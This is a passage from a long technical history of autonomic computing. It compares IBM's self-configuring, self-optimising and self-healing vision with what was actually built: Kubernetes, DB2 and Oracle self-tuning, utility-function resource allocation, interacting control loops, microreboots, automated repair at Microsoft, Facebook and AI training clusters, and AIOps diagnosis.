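To test how far such errors can spread, Barletta and colleagues corrupted individual values in the data that Kubernetes stores about its own state (*Mutiny! How Does Kubernetes Fail, and What Can We Do About It?*, 2024). About 24% of the errors left a service with too many or too few resources, 4% broke its networking, and 3% caused failures across the whole cluster. One wrong value can therefore bring down a cluster whose controllers are all working as designed, although the percentages don't measure how often real clusters fail, because the faults were artificial.

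### How the two designs differ

| | IBM's forecast | Kubernetes and similar systems |
|---|---|---|
| How components find each other | By function, through a registry | Mostly by a name that people chose |
| How they agree terms | Negotiation, with refusals and counter-offers | People declare what a program needs, and a scheduler assigns it |
| Who resolves conflicts | The components | Central software, following priorities and quotas that people set |
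| What makes components compatible | Shared standards for describing very different products | Standard containers and one common interface |
| What people write | Broad goals | The declared state, often in detail |

On Kephart and Chess's scale, the industry got as far as programs finding their partners by name. A web program in Kubernetes can reach a database by the name "checkout-database", whichever machine it is on, but a person has normally decided that the program should use that database.

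Negotiation mattered in IBM's design because every component was different and had its own manager. Containers removed many of these differences. If any machine in a cluster can run any of the programs, a scheduler can pick any machine with room. The later design is also easier to inspect, since an engineer can read the declared state in one place instead of reconstructing it from agreements between components. But people have to write and maintain the declared state, which makes the design closer to the machine-readable blueprint Microsoft announced in 2003 than to IBM's self-assembling components.

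Some of IBM's idea survived. Engineers can write extra controllers that each run one particular product, for example by adding a copy of a database and connecting it to the others. These controllers are much like IBM's autonomic managers, but they act on a shared declared state instead of negotiating with one another.

Burns and colleagues, who worked on Google's systems, reported in *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes* (2016) that configuration had taken more of their effort than any other problem. They also wrote that almost no system kept a usable record of which services depended on which others. IBM's accounting example had relied on such a record.

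Open standards had a mixed record in self-configuration. Kubernetes is open source, and many competing companies sell compatible versions, which supports Ganek and Corbi's case for openness. But its common interface grew out of working software that one company had written. In cloud computing, Foster and Kesselman saw Amazon's own interface becoming "almost a de facto standard" because so many customers used it.

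### Configuration mistakes after automation

Operators were making configuration mistakes long before any of these tools became common. In *Why do Internet services fail, and what can be done about it?* (2003), Oppenheimer and colleagues examined three large internet services and found that operator error was the largest cause of failure in two of them. Most of those errors were configuration errors. In *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (2011), Yin and colleagues analysed 546 configuration mistakes in a commercial storage system and four open-source programs. Between 70% and 85% were wrong values for individual settings.

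Google was heavily automated and ran Borg throughout the period from 2010 to 2017. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) classified what triggered the outages in the company's incident reports from those years. New software releases accounted for 37% and configuration changes for 31%, while hardware failures accounted for only about 2%.

More recent research is consistent with this, though it measures slightly different things. Ghosh and colleagues' *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) traced about 40% of 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams to code and configuration bugs combined. *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests* (Rahman and colleagues, 2023) found more than 1,000 security mistakes in about 2,000 files of declared state. Many of those files may never have run in a real business, so this is evidence about how people write them, not about outages.

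These studies show that automation took over applying configurations but left people to decide what those configurations should be, and people still often get this wrong. The studies don't show that automation made configuration less reliable. As software gets better at handling broken disks and dead machines, configuration will cause a larger share of the remaining outages even if the number of mistakes stays the same or falls. Companies also change their configurations far more often than they did in 2001, and the studies don't report failures per change.

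### Numbered levels in telecommunications

Telephone companies adopted something much closer to IBM's original scheme. Their networks combine equipment from many makers, and they can't replace it all with identical machines. In 2019 TM Forum, an industry association, published a scale for autonomous networks that runs from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 5, where the network runs itself in all circumstances. It resembles both the scale for self-driving cars and Ganek and Corbi's five levels.

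The scale divides operating work into tasks such as gathering data, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision, and records whether people or software do each one. At Level 3, software can adjust parts of the network by itself under set conditions. At Level 4, it must predict problems and act on them across several parts, such as the radio masts and the links that connect them. People still state what they want, which the industry calls *intent* and IBM would have called policy.

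Level 4 became the industry's main target. China Mobile, the world's largest mobile company by subscribers, aimed to reach it by 2025. This commitment to a specific level and year was firmer than any IBM made about its own top levels.

A network's level of autonomy is still hard to score. TM Forum's method began as a way for companies to assess themselves, and a company that has announced a target has an interest in meeting it. Suppliers such as Huawei, which helped to develop the scale, also sell equipment for reaching its higher levels. A company can also be at Level 4 for one job, such as handling faults in its radio network, while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Companies that announce they have reached Level 4 therefore need to specify which jobs that covers and who did the assessment.

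## Self-optimisation in databases and server fleets

Self-optimisation means that a system chooses the settings that determine how fast and how cheaply it runs. Kubernetes, for example, will keep five copies of a program running once somebody has specified five, but a self-optimising system would choose the number itself. IBM's researchers wanted software to choose the option worth most to the business. They favoured doing this with utility functions, which assign a numerical value to every possible state of a system.

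Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues noted in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (2004) that the idea of allocating computing by its value to users went back at least to 1968, when Sutherland proposed a futures market in computer time. That scheme and several later ones required users to decide what a given amount of computing was worth to them, which few companies know. Companies have a better idea of what slow service costs them, since some contracts set a penalty for it. Walsh and colleagues therefore had people put a value on service quality, such as response time, and had software calculate what servers were worth.

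### How Unity shared out servers

IBM tested the method in Unity, a small prototype data centre that Tesauro, Chess and colleagues described in *A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (2004). Each application had its own manager, and a separate program called the resource arbiter divided the servers among the applications.

1. An administrator gives each manager a utility function, such as 1,000 points for fast responses, falling to zero for slow ones.
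2. The manager predicts how well the application would perform with no servers, one server, two servers and so on, at the demand it expects.
3. It converts those predictions into points and sends the arbiter a list of what each number of servers is worth.
4. The arbiter picks the allocation with the highest total.

In symbols, each manager calculates

Û(R) = max over C of U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

where R is the number of servers, D′ is the expected demand, C stands for the application's own settings, S is the predicted level of service and U is its value. Taking the maximum over C means the manager assumes it will use the best settings for each number of servers. The arbiter then makes the sum of all the Û values as large as it can with the servers available.

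Suppose a share-trading site and a long batch job have three servers between them. The batch job's values below come from IBM's test, and the trading site's are invented to represent a fairly busy period.

| Servers for trading | Servers for batch job | Value of trading | Value of batch job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 350 | 350 |
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| 2 | 1 | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
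| 3 | 0 | 980 | 0 | 980 |

The arbiter gives two servers to trading. If demand then drops so that one server is worth 950 points to the trading site and two are worth 980, the best total is 950 + 300 = 1,250, so one server moves to the batch job. The arbiter needs no information about what either application does, which makes it easy to add new applications. With three servers, it can check every combination. For large data centres the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody expects a method to be both fast and exact in every case, but standard optimisation software can handle it.

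In the real test, which lasted just under ten minutes, the arbiter moved servers back and forth as demand on a simulated trading site rose and fell. At the highest peak, even three servers could not bring response times low enough to earn the site any points, so the arbiter gave all three to the batch job until demand dropped. This was the right decision according to the utility function, but a company might not want to abandon its customers at the busiest moment of the day, and would then have needed a different function.

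It is easy to choose a utility function that misstates what administrators want. *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011) describes a function for cooling a data centre that gave zero points if any of ten temperature sensors went over the limit. It scored a room with one hot sensor the same as a room with ten, although most administrators would much prefer the first. Kephart solved this by replacing the sharp limit with a gradual one. In another IBM experiment, software moved programs onto fewer servers and switched off the rest, saving up to 65% of the power without breaking any service agreement. The results depended heavily on which utility function the researchers chose.

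Unity also needed an accurate model of each application. Walsh and colleagues built one for the trading site by running it at several levels of demand with one, two and three servers, for 15 minutes each time. They acknowledged that this would not be feasible for more complex systems, where software would have to learn the model while running. They also ignored the business lost while a server switched from one application to another. A follow-up paper, *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems* (Tesauro, Das and colleagues, 2005), compared a model from queuing theory with reinforcement learning, which learns from experience what servers are worth and needs no such model.

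*Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions* (Kephart and Das, 2007) described how IBM built the method into two commercial products. Kephart later identified them as WebSphere Extended Deployment, which managed applications, and Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator, which assigned servers. The orchestrator had originally requested estimates of how often an application would miss its response-time goal with a given number of servers, while WebSphere reported how many processor cycles it needed. The simplest solution was for WebSphere to report the utility of the servers, but the products had different release schedules, so IBM had to make the change in stages. In a June 2011 IBM review of autonomic computing's first decade, Kephart called utility functions "proven practical in several scenarios" but said researchers still had to show that they worked with more than a few components.

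### Feedback in databases before DB2

Tuning databases took operators a lot of time. *Self-Managing Technology in Database Management Systems* (Chaudhuri, Dageville and Lohman, 2004) cited a 2001 survey by an Oracle user group in which database administrators spent 55% of their time on ongoing management, including monitoring and tuning.

In the early 1990s, researchers at ETH Zurich had tried to automate some of this work in the COMFORT project. One problem they worked on was locking. A database locks a record while a transaction is changing it, and other transactions that need the record have to wait. The waiting transactions hold locks too, so if too many run at once, nearly all can end up blocked. Administrators usually prevented this with a fixed limit on simultaneous transactions, but the right limit depended on the mix of work, and one set too low made transactions queue unnecessarily.

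Weikum, Moenkeberg and colleagues explained in *Self-tuning Database Technology and Information Services* (2002) how COMFORT replaced the fixed limit with a control loop. The software divided the number of locks held by all transactions by the number held by transactions that were not blocked. If all transactions held 130 locks and the unblocked ones held 100, the ratio was 1.3. Experiments showed that the database was in serious danger at a ratio of around 1.3, whatever the mix of transactions. The software therefore held back new transactions whenever the ratio was too high or it predicted that admitting another would make it so. This wasn't enough, because newly started transactions could push the database into trouble very quickly, so the researchers had to let the software cancel some of them and restart them later.

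The best versions performed much better than a fixed limit. But Weikum and colleagues needed special techniques for each setting they automated, because a simple feedback loop could overreact and swing between two equally bad states. They recommended predicting the effect of a change before making it. By 2002 they considered some tuning problems solved, including the choice of *indexes*, which let a database find records without reading a whole table. They thought good methods for dividing up a running database's memory were still "badly missing".

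### How DB2 came to tune itself

IBM's DB2 database had almost 150 settings. Lohman (2004), in *A DB2 That Manages Itself?*, wrote that users didn't know how these affected one another and had to restart the database for a change to take effect. IBM had started a project to automate this work in early 2000, more than a year before Horn's manifesto, and its researchers interviewed over 120 customers about what they needed. Lohman's long-term goal was complete automation, though at first the administrator would have the final say.

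The researchers first made many of the settings adjustable while the database was running. They also built the Configuration Advisor, which asked an administrator seven questions:

- How much of the computer's memory can the database use?
- Will it handle short transactions, complex queries or a mixture?
- How many queries does a typical transaction contain?
- Which matters more, fast queries or fast recovery after a crash?
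- How many local and remote connections will there be?
- Does the database already contain data?
- How strictly must it keep simultaneous transactions from affecting one another?

IBM's performance experts had written equations linking almost 40 of the most important settings to the answers. For instance, a database for complex reports generally needs more memory for sorting than one that records sales. The advisor applied the equations in seconds. *Automatic Database Configuration and Memory Tuning* (Storm, 2006) shows a sample run in which the advisor raised the main memory cache from 1,000 pages to more than 2.3 million.

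The advisor encoded experts' knowledge but didn't adjust its recommendations based on how they performed. Given the same computer and the same answers to its questions, it always produced the same configuration, even if the workload changed completely between morning and night. IBM's *Using the DB2 autoconfigure command to configure database parameters* describes the recommended values as a starting point that administrators can fine-tune.

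DB2 9, released in July 2006, added the Self-Tuning Memory Manager, which used feedback to divide a database's memory among jobs such as caching records, sorting results and tracking locks. At intervals, it measured which jobs would benefit most from more memory and gave them memory from jobs that had more than enough. If allowed, it could also take spare memory from the operating system. It then set the time until its next check.

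To prevent overcorrection, the memory manager could enlarge a memory area by at most 50% at a time, or shrink it by at most 20%. It could still adapt quickly, because it could make up to 60 adjustments an hour. At that rate, a cache could grow from 1,000 pages to 2.3 million in about 20 minutes.

Storm reported a test on a two-terabyte database in which the memory manager increased transactions per minute by 300%. The test started from the small default caches on a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, so the gain was over an untuned database, which is much easier to improve than one tuned by an expert.

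In another test, IBM's researchers deliberately deleted some indexes to imitate an administrator's mistake, and the average query time rose from 959 seconds to 6,206. The memory manager gave more memory to sorting, which cut the average by 63% to 2,285 seconds, still more than twice the original time. The real remedy was to restore the indexes, which the memory manager could not do. By reducing the slowdown, it could even have made the mistake harder to notice.

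### What DB2's users thought

From autumn 2005 to winter 2006, IBM reviewed DB2's self-managing features through surveys, discussions and experiments. Lightstone, Lohman and colleagues reported in *Making DB2 Products Self-Managing* (2006) that several hundred people took part, including customers, consultants and IBM staff. More than a dozen independent consultants rated the usefulness of eleven features on a scale from one to ten. The review covered version 8.2.2, so it included the Configuration Advisor but not the memory manager, which was added later.

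The three features with the highest ratings were all extremely easy to use. Consultants disagreed most about features for small and medium-sized businesses, few of which had the skills to manage without them. Consultants who worked with small companies valued these features, while those who worked with large ones did not. One feature got consistently low ratings because it had a complicated interface and made data less available. IBM concealed the names of the features in its results, so readers cannot tell how any particular feature was rated.

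The review found that people used features that were on by default 20 times as often as features they had to invoke themselves. Lightstone and colleagues did not explain how they calculated this figure, and some of the difference arises because a feature that is on by default counts as used even by people who have never heard of it. A feature like the Design Advisor also required some expertise. But a large gap is plausible, because the review also found that average users, who most needed help with tuning, were generally unaware of DB2's advanced features.

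Experts, by contrast, knew about the features but needed them least. They got little from advice on one-off decisions, but valued software that took over frequent chores they had no time for. A good example was DB2's *throttled* maintenance tasks, such as backing up data and collecting statistics about it. These ran continuously in the background and slowed down whenever customers' work picked up, so administrators no longer had to reserve hours of quiet time for them.

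Several customers asked for better ways to monitor the automation and understand its decisions, and they trusted software that adapted to results more than software that applied fixed formulas. Lightstone and colleagues concluded from the project that every automatic feature must have an off switch, because many managers of database administrators would refuse to buy a feature without one. They also wanted software never to override a setting that a person had deliberately chosen, because people could see the whole system and each automatic component had information only about its own part.

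In DB2 9, IBM made the Configuration Advisor run automatically whenever somebody created a database, using typical answers if nobody supplied any, and turned on memory tuning by default for new databases. DB2 had therefore gone from recommending settings to applying them, in the order Kephart and Chess had predicted. Automatic memory tuning came about four years after the improved advisor of 2002.

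### Oracle's Autonomous Database and machine learning

Oracle went further in 2017 with the Autonomous Database, which it called "self-driving". The service runs in Oracle's own cloud, where the company installs the software, applies patches, makes backups and adds computing power as demand rises. Lightstone and colleagues had been adding automation to a product that had to work on many kinds of customers' machines, whereas Oracle could choose the machines.

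In 2019 Oracle added automatic indexing to its database. The software finds an index that might help, builds it hidden from customers' queries, and tests it on queries the database has run before. If those queries get faster, the software puts the index into use without anyone's approval. This testing was an advance on DB2's advisor, which had relied on estimates of how an index would perform. But when Oracle introduced automatic indexing in the Autonomous Database, it left the feature off by default, so customers had to know about it and turn it on, as with DB2's early features.

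Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to replace experts' equations with machine learning. In *Automatic Database Management System Tuning Through Large-scale Machine Learning* (2017), Van Aken, Pavlo and colleagues described OtterTune, which collected performance data from earlier tuning sessions on other databases. To tune a new database, it found past workloads similar to the new database's workload, used them to predict which settings would work, tried those settings and learned from the results. In the researchers' tests, its recommendations were as good as or better than those of existing tools and an expert. The researchers founded a company to sell the service, but the company closed in 2024. This is weak evidence against the technology, because start-ups can fail for many reasons.

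Many databases still need manual tuning. PostgreSQL, one of the most popular open-source databases, normally reserves only 128 megabytes for its main memory cache, even on a server with hundreds of gigabytes, and this was still true of version 18, released in September 2025. Its developers recommend a much larger cache on a dedicated server, but an administrator has to set it. PostgreSQL does automate some routine maintenance. Since 2008 it has, by default, cleared out old versions of records and updated the statistics it uses to plan queries.

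### Choosing the number and size of copies

Server fleets have two simple ways to match computing power to demand: running more copies of a program, or giving each copy more processor time and memory. Kubernetes can automatically change the number of copies with this rule:

desired copies = ceiling(current copies × measured load ÷ target load)

"Ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. If four copies use an average of 90% of their processor allowance and the target is 60%, the rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6 copies. Spreading the same work over six copies brings average use down to 60%. If average use later falls to 30%, the rule gives 6 × 30 ÷ 60 = 3 copies.

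By default, Kubernetes ignores differences of up to 10% between the measured load and the target. It also waits five minutes before removing copies, in case demand returns. People set the target and the minimum and maximum number of copies.

The rule is much easier to use than Unity's method because it requires no model of the program, but it relies on extra copies sharing the work. Suppose a checkout program is slow because it is waiting for an overloaded database, which the rule does not detect. The program's processors are mostly idle, so the rule may remove copies while customers are waiting. If the program's target is based on waiting requests instead, the rule will add copies, which may send the database even more work.

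Google's Autopilot mostly adjusts how much processor time and memory each copy of a program on the Borg system can use. A program that goes over its memory limit may be killed, so engineers who set limits by hand tend to ask for too much. Autopilot sets the limits from records of past use, giving more weight to recent data. One version compares many possible ways of setting the limit and picks the one that would have worked best so far. It penalises limits that are too low or too high, and changes that are too frequent. This scoring is close to a utility function, except that Autopilot's engineers choose the weights, so program owners normally don't have to.

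*Autopilot* (Rzadca et al., 2020) measured *slack*, the part of a limit that a program doesn't use. Slack averaged 23% for programs under Autopilot and 46% for programs whose limits people had set. At those rates, a program that uses 5.4 gigabytes of memory would reserve 10 gigabytes under a manual limit and about 7 under Autopilot. Autopilot also cut the number of jobs severely affected by memory failures to a tenth, even though its limits were tighter.

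The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because teams could choose whether to use Autopilot and the two groups of programs may have differed in other ways. Still, higher or lower limits alone can't easily explain both less waste and fewer failures, since raising limits reduces failures but increases waste, and lowering them does the reverse. Programs using Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the resources used across Google's fleet. Google had to do a lot to persuade engineers to adopt it, including showing them beforehand what Autopilot would recommend, and it moved some kinds of programs over automatically.

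### When two loops interfere

Two control loops that each work perfectly alone can fail when they run together. For example, one loop might change the number of copies while another changes the processor allowance of each copy, with both using the Kubernetes rule to aim for a load of 60%.

1. Four copies are running at 90%. The first loop multiplies the number of copies by 1.5, giving six.
2. At the same moment, the second loop multiplies each copy's allowance by 1.5. Total capacity is now 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times what it was, and the load falls to 40%.
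3. Both loops now find too much capacity. Each multiplies by 40 ÷ 60, or two-thirds, which brings back four copies at their original size.
4. The load returns to 90%, and the cycle starts again.

Either loop alone would have reached 60% in one step and stopped. Together they correct the same error twice, so they overshoot the target by the size of the original error. Kubernetes' developers therefore advise against using its two automatic scalers on the same measure of processor or memory use.

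One way to prevent this is for each loop to make a smaller correction, multiplying by about 1.22 instead of 1.5, so that the two together would reach 60% exactly. But each would then be too slow if the other were switched off. The loops can also work at different speeds. Unity's application managers adjusted their settings within seconds, while the arbiter moved servers over minutes, so the managers had time to settle before the next reallocation. In DB2, databases on the same computer exchanged information about how much each needed memory and adjusted their demands in response.

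These solutions get harder to apply as the number of loops grows. Chaudhuri and colleagues warned that separate controllers could enter an unstable "tug of war". A central controller would have information about more of the system but would not scale well, and combining the two approaches could still produce conflicts. Weikum and colleagues considered interactions between components to be the key problem for future work, and proposed building databases from much simpler parts so that their behaviour would be easier to predict.

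In a 2011 review for IBM, Kephart reported good progress in applying feedback to individual components and to clusters of servers. But he said researchers still needed to understand how multiple feedback loops behaved together, which was the part of the 2001 programme he had considered new. IBM's own experiments had produced unplanned effects when the software managers controlling power and performance did not communicate properly.

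### Which kinds of tuning now run unattended

Software now does several kinds of tuning without human approval. It divides memory inside databases such as DB2, collects the statistics that databases use to plan queries, changes the number of copies of a program within set limits, and sets memory limits for much of Google's fleet. In each case it can measure the result fairly quickly and easily reverse a bad change. Indexes are harder to automate, because building one on a large table takes time and every index slows later changes to the data. Software can choose and test indexes, but companies have been more cautious about letting it act on them without approval.

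IBM's forecast that software would tune systems by itself was largely right, but it was less successful in predicting how. Kubernetes gives each program a target load, which is a goal in IBM's terms, but a target of 60% doesn't indicate whether the checkout matters more than the monthly accounts. People still decide that through priorities, quotas and budgets. Unity's arbiter was meant to make this decision, but people had to put a number on what each service was worth.

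## Self-healing: restart, replacement and diagnosis

IBM forecast that self-healing systems would get a failed service running again and find out why it failed. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* described software that would work out the cause from log files, install a known patch that matched it, and then retest the system. A repair therefore required a correct diagnosis and a patch that somebody had already written.

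The self-healing systems that large companies later built mostly restart or replace whatever has failed and leave people to diagnose the cause afterward.

### Accepting failure and recovering quickly

The case for working this way came from recovery-oriented computing, a project that David Patterson at Berkeley and Armando Fox at Stanford led from 2001 to 2006. Two months after Horn's first speech, *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) stated the project's premise that hardware, software and people inevitably fail, and that engineers should therefore put their effort into recovery and repair.

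Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, based the argument on a standard formula:

availability = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR)

A system with a mean time to failure (MTTF) of 1,000 hours and a mean time to repair (MTTR) of 10 hours has an availability of 1,000 ÷ 1,010, or about 99.0%. If engineers cut the repair time to 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours, availability rises to 1,000 ÷ 1,000.1, or about 99.99%, and downtime falls from about 87 hours a year to 53 minutes. To get the same result with 10-hour repairs, they would have to make the system run for 100,000 hours between failures, more than 11 years.

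Fox also argued that repair times are easier to check than failure times. Disk makers quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which few customers could verify, whereas anyone can time a repair that takes hours. Short outages also do less harm to a company's reputation. In April 2002 most of eBay's services were down for 280 minutes. A six-minute outage every week would have given eBay about the same availability over a year but probably wouldn't have made the news.

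The project also covered operators' mistakes, which Fox blamed for more than half of outages. Its researchers were adding an undo function to an email server so that an administrator could reverse a mistake that would otherwise have destroyed data.

Recovery-oriented computing differed from IBM's plan in method, but the two groups were on good terms. Kephart and Chess credited Patterson's group with a promising start on fast recovery. They also acknowledged that a component whose supplier had failed might simply find another supplier instead of attempting a diagnosis, which is close to what happened. IBM's 2011 review counted recovery-oriented computing as part of the field and listed a 2002 report by Patterson's group as that year's most cited paper on autonomic computing.

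### Restarting one component at a time

Restarting works because many bugs appear only under particular conditions, such as two requests each waiting for the other, or memory that has slowly filled up. A restart returns the program to its starting state, which is usually the state its programmers have tested most. But restarting a whole program interrupts everyone using it. In *Microreboot* (2004), Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether restarting only the faulty component would work as well.

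They rebuilt an auction website so that its components kept no important data of their own. Bids and accounts went into a database, and details of each user's visit went into a separate store, so a component could restart without losing them. When requests failed, a recovery manager worked out which components those requests had passed through and restarted the most suspicious. If that didn't help, it tried progressively larger restarts:

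1. the faulty component, along with any others that had to restart with it, which took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds
2. the part of the program that produced the web pages, which took about 1 second
3. the whole auction application, which took about 8 seconds
4. the server process running the application, which took about 19 seconds
5. the operating system

If none of these worked, or if the same failure kept coming back, the manager alerted a person.

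The researchers simulated 500 simultaneous users and introduced three faults, ten minutes apart. Restarting the server process caused an average of 3,917 failed requests per fault, compared with 78 for a microreboot. The website also kept serving most other requests while one component restarted.

Microreboots also make false alarms more tolerable. Each one causes 78 failed requests, so 50 cause 3,900, slightly fewer than one process restart. A failure detector could therefore raise 49 false alarms for each real failure, a false alarm rate of 98%, and customers would still be no worse off than with one process restart per real failure.

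In a wider test, component restarts dealt with 19 of 26 kinds of fault. In four of those 19, the fault had written wrong but plausible data, such as swapped user identities, and someone might still have to correct the database by hand. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, which limits the result, and chose them on advice from industry because they could find no systematic study of real faults. They had also designed the website for restarting. Older programs that keep important data in memory can lose it in a restart.

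Candea and colleagues cited an estimate that up to 80% of the bugs that cause failures in working systems have no fix available at the time of the failure. If that is right, even perfect diagnosis would find a patch to install in only a minority of cases, which explains much of the difficulty with IBM's plan.

### Repair at Microsoft and Facebook

Microsoft used these ideas on a large scale in Autopilot, which ran the data centres behind its search engine and is unrelated to Google's later system of the same name. Isard (2007) wrote that the design followed recovery-oriented computing and that autonomic computing had more ambitious goals.

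Small programs called watchdogs test each computer and report "OK", "Warning" or "Error". A single error from any watchdog marks the computer as failed. Autopilot then picks one of four responses, based on the kind of error and the computer's recent history:

- *Do nothing*, if the computer has been healthy for days or weeks and the fault may have been a passing one.
- *Reboot* it.
- *Re-image* it, which means wiping its disks and reinstalling the operating system.
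- *Replace* it. Technicians went through the data centre every week or two, swapping dead computers for spares.

After a repair, the computer goes on probation. If it runs without errors for long enough, Autopilot marks it healthy again. Otherwise it gets another repair. Autopilot also limits how many computers can be under repair at once, because a faulty watchdog might otherwise cause it to reboot a whole data centre.

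Isard explained that because Autopilot treated the whole computer as the unit of failure, it did not have to identify which program caused a fault. At one point, some computers would stop detecting half their memory until somebody rebooted them. Microsoft added a watchdog that checked for this symptom, so Autopilot could handle the problem without anyone knowing its cause.

Automatic restart and replacement only work if the applications can tolerate them. Microsoft required programs on Autopilot to survive being killed without warning, and to keep a copy of all vital data on other machines. Companies with older software, IBM's intended customers, could not get the same benefits without rewriting it.

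Facebook introduced a similar system, FBAR, in 2011. It began as scripts that one engineer wrote to save time on repetitive repairs. When a web server's disk fails, FBAR confirms the fault, takes the server out of service and requests a new disk. After a technician fits the disk, FBAR checks the server and returns it to service. Facebook estimated that FBAR, which two engineers maintained, was doing the work of about 200 full-time administrators and managed more than half of the company's infrastructure. The engineer who built FBAR published that estimate without explaining how Facebook calculated it. The 200 are administrators Facebook would otherwise have needed, and it had probably never hired most of them.

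Repairing a whole rack of servers is harder, because dozens of teams may have programs on it and each program needs different treatment. Facebook could simply stop sending requests to an ordinary web server. A server holding an index in memory can tolerate a long network interruption, but even a brief loss of power forces it to reload the index. A database copy recovers quickly from a short power cut but falls too far behind if it loses its connection for hours. Facebook's software therefore chose a response based on the type and length of the interruption, and first checked that the remaining servers could carry the load. If they couldn't, it stopped and left the decision to people.

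Cluster managers have made the basic technique available to any company. In Kubernetes, an engineer can specify a health check for each program, such as requesting a web page every ten seconds. If a copy of the program fails several checks in a row, Kubernetes restarts it. If a whole machine stops responding, Kubernetes starts replacement copies on other machines. But if a bug crashes the program every time it starts, Kubernetes keeps restarting it at longer and longer intervals until somebody fixes the bug.

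### How many faults software handles alone

Few companies publish the share of faults they repair without human help. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, Xu and colleagues, 2018) reports it for Facebook's network. The other figures come from three clusters that train AI models, one with about 2,000 processors on Microsoft's cloud (*SIGMA*, 2025), a much larger one (Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026), and one with 504 processors (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026).

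| Source | What failed | Share that software handled alone |
|---|---|---|
| Meza and colleagues | Switches connecting the servers in a rack, April 2018 | 99.7% |
| Meza and colleagues | Switches connecting the racks, April 2018 | 99.5% |
| Meza and colleagues | Core devices connecting data centres, April 2018 | 75% |
| *SIGMA* | Training jobs hit by hardware failures | 43% in March 2025, 98% in July |
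| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A training run of about four weeks | 90% (89 of 99 failures) |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | Training jobs that software retried automatically | 33% (4 of 12 series of retries) |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each source counted different events. Facebook's network figures include many faults that software could clear in seconds by restarting a switch or one of its connections. They also count faults rather than the work each one takes, and the few that software cannot clear can take up most of the operators' time. Meza and colleagues found that most of the failures that software could not repair involved maintenance, broken hardware or wrong configurations.

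*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reported that many core devices ran other companies' software, which was incompatible with Facebook's repair system. This explains the lower figure for those devices. Horn had expected self-management to cover equipment from every maker, but at Facebook it worked best on equipment the company had designed for the purpose.

The *SIGMA* cluster improved the most, with average recovery time falling from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to about 10 minutes in July as its engineers added more rules for recognising known faults. For unfamiliar faults, a language-model agent compared measurements across machines to find the faulty machine. The March figures are a little doubtful, because *SIGMA* describes recovery that month as entirely manual but also reports that software handled 43% of failures.

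Training clusters are a hard test for self-healing. A website can lose one of its many servers without customers noticing, but a fault in one processor can stop a training job running on thousands. Reflection's first stage of training used 6,144 processors and had to recover 103 times in about three weeks. The median time from failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes, and the job then took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed. Reflection therefore estimated that a typical restart lost about an hour in total. A company can report a much shorter repair time by measuring only until the program starts running again.

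The 504-processor cluster had the least encouraging result, although it was also the smallest sample. Automatic retries restored training in only a third of cases, because retrying doesn't help when the fault is still there. When retries worked, median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for manual recovery. Much of this advantage came at night and on weekends, when people were slow to respond.

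### Why diagnosis lagged behind

Software can replace a faulty machine once it has identified which one is faulty, even if the cause is unknown. Preventing the next failure usually requires finding the cause, which is much harder.

Diagnosis is difficult partly because symptoms often appear far from their cause. When network cards failed in Reflection's cluster, the training job hung instead of crashing or reporting an error, because a bug in the communication software kept the error from reaching the rest of the program. A timer eventually killed the job. Software could restart it without a diagnosis, but to explain the delay, an engineer had to connect the hanging program to a broken network card and the bug in the communication software.

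Software could trace a failure back through a system if it had an accurate map of which components depended on which others. IBM's accounting example included such a map, but real systems change constantly and few companies keep theirs current. Kephart warned in 2005 that even collecting the relevant data in one place could be difficult when a fault involved several components. He also noted that statistical models of a system would have to relearn continually, from little data, as the system and its workload changed.

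Machine learning also needs many examples of failures with known causes, but serious failures are rare, and engineers try to prevent each one from recurring. Researchers can introduce faults deliberately, as Candea and colleagues did, but those faults may be simpler than real ones.

Fast recovery can make diagnosis harder, because restarting a program clears its memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong. But delaying the restart to collect that evidence causes more requests to fail. In the auction experiment, each second of delay after a fault in the busiest component caused about 102 failed requests, more than the 78 lost in an average microreboot. Operators of large websites therefore usually restore service first and investigate afterwards, using whatever logs they have saved.

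### From Pinpoint to AIOps

Researchers began applying statistics to the problem around the time IBM published its manifesto. Fox described Pinpoint, a tool his group built with colleagues at Berkeley. It tagged customers' requests, recorded which components each passed through, and looked for components that appeared unusually often in failed requests.

Suppose 2% of all requests to a shop fail, but 60% of requests that use the gift-voucher component fail. That component is probably at fault, even if the error message comes from the checkout. Pinpoint used this kind of correlation to find faulty components without a map of the system or knowing what the components were for. In experiments, it identified them accurately with few false alarms. But if every request that uses the voucher component also uses the discount component, the method can't distinguish a fault in one from a fault in the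 other. It also identifies only the component, so a programmer still has to find the bug inside it.

Hewlett-Packard and IBM tried a related method that looked for measurements, such as processor load or disk activity, that changed when a service missed its performance targets. Fox later reported in *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)* that Hewlett-Packard had put some of the project's detection and diagnosis technology into its monitoring products. Fox recommended automating a response only if acting on a false alarm would do little harm. Otherwise, software would point out interesting patterns and leave the diagnosis to people.

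By the late 2010s, many companies were selling such tools under the name AIOps, a term from Gartner that came to stand for "artificial intelligence for IT operations". IBM launched Watson AIOps in 2020. These products typically look for unusual readings, group alerts that seem to belong to the same incident and suggest a likely cause. Grouping helps because one broken database can set off hundreds of alerts. But everything that depends on the database goes wrong at about the same time, so statistics alone may not show which fault came first.

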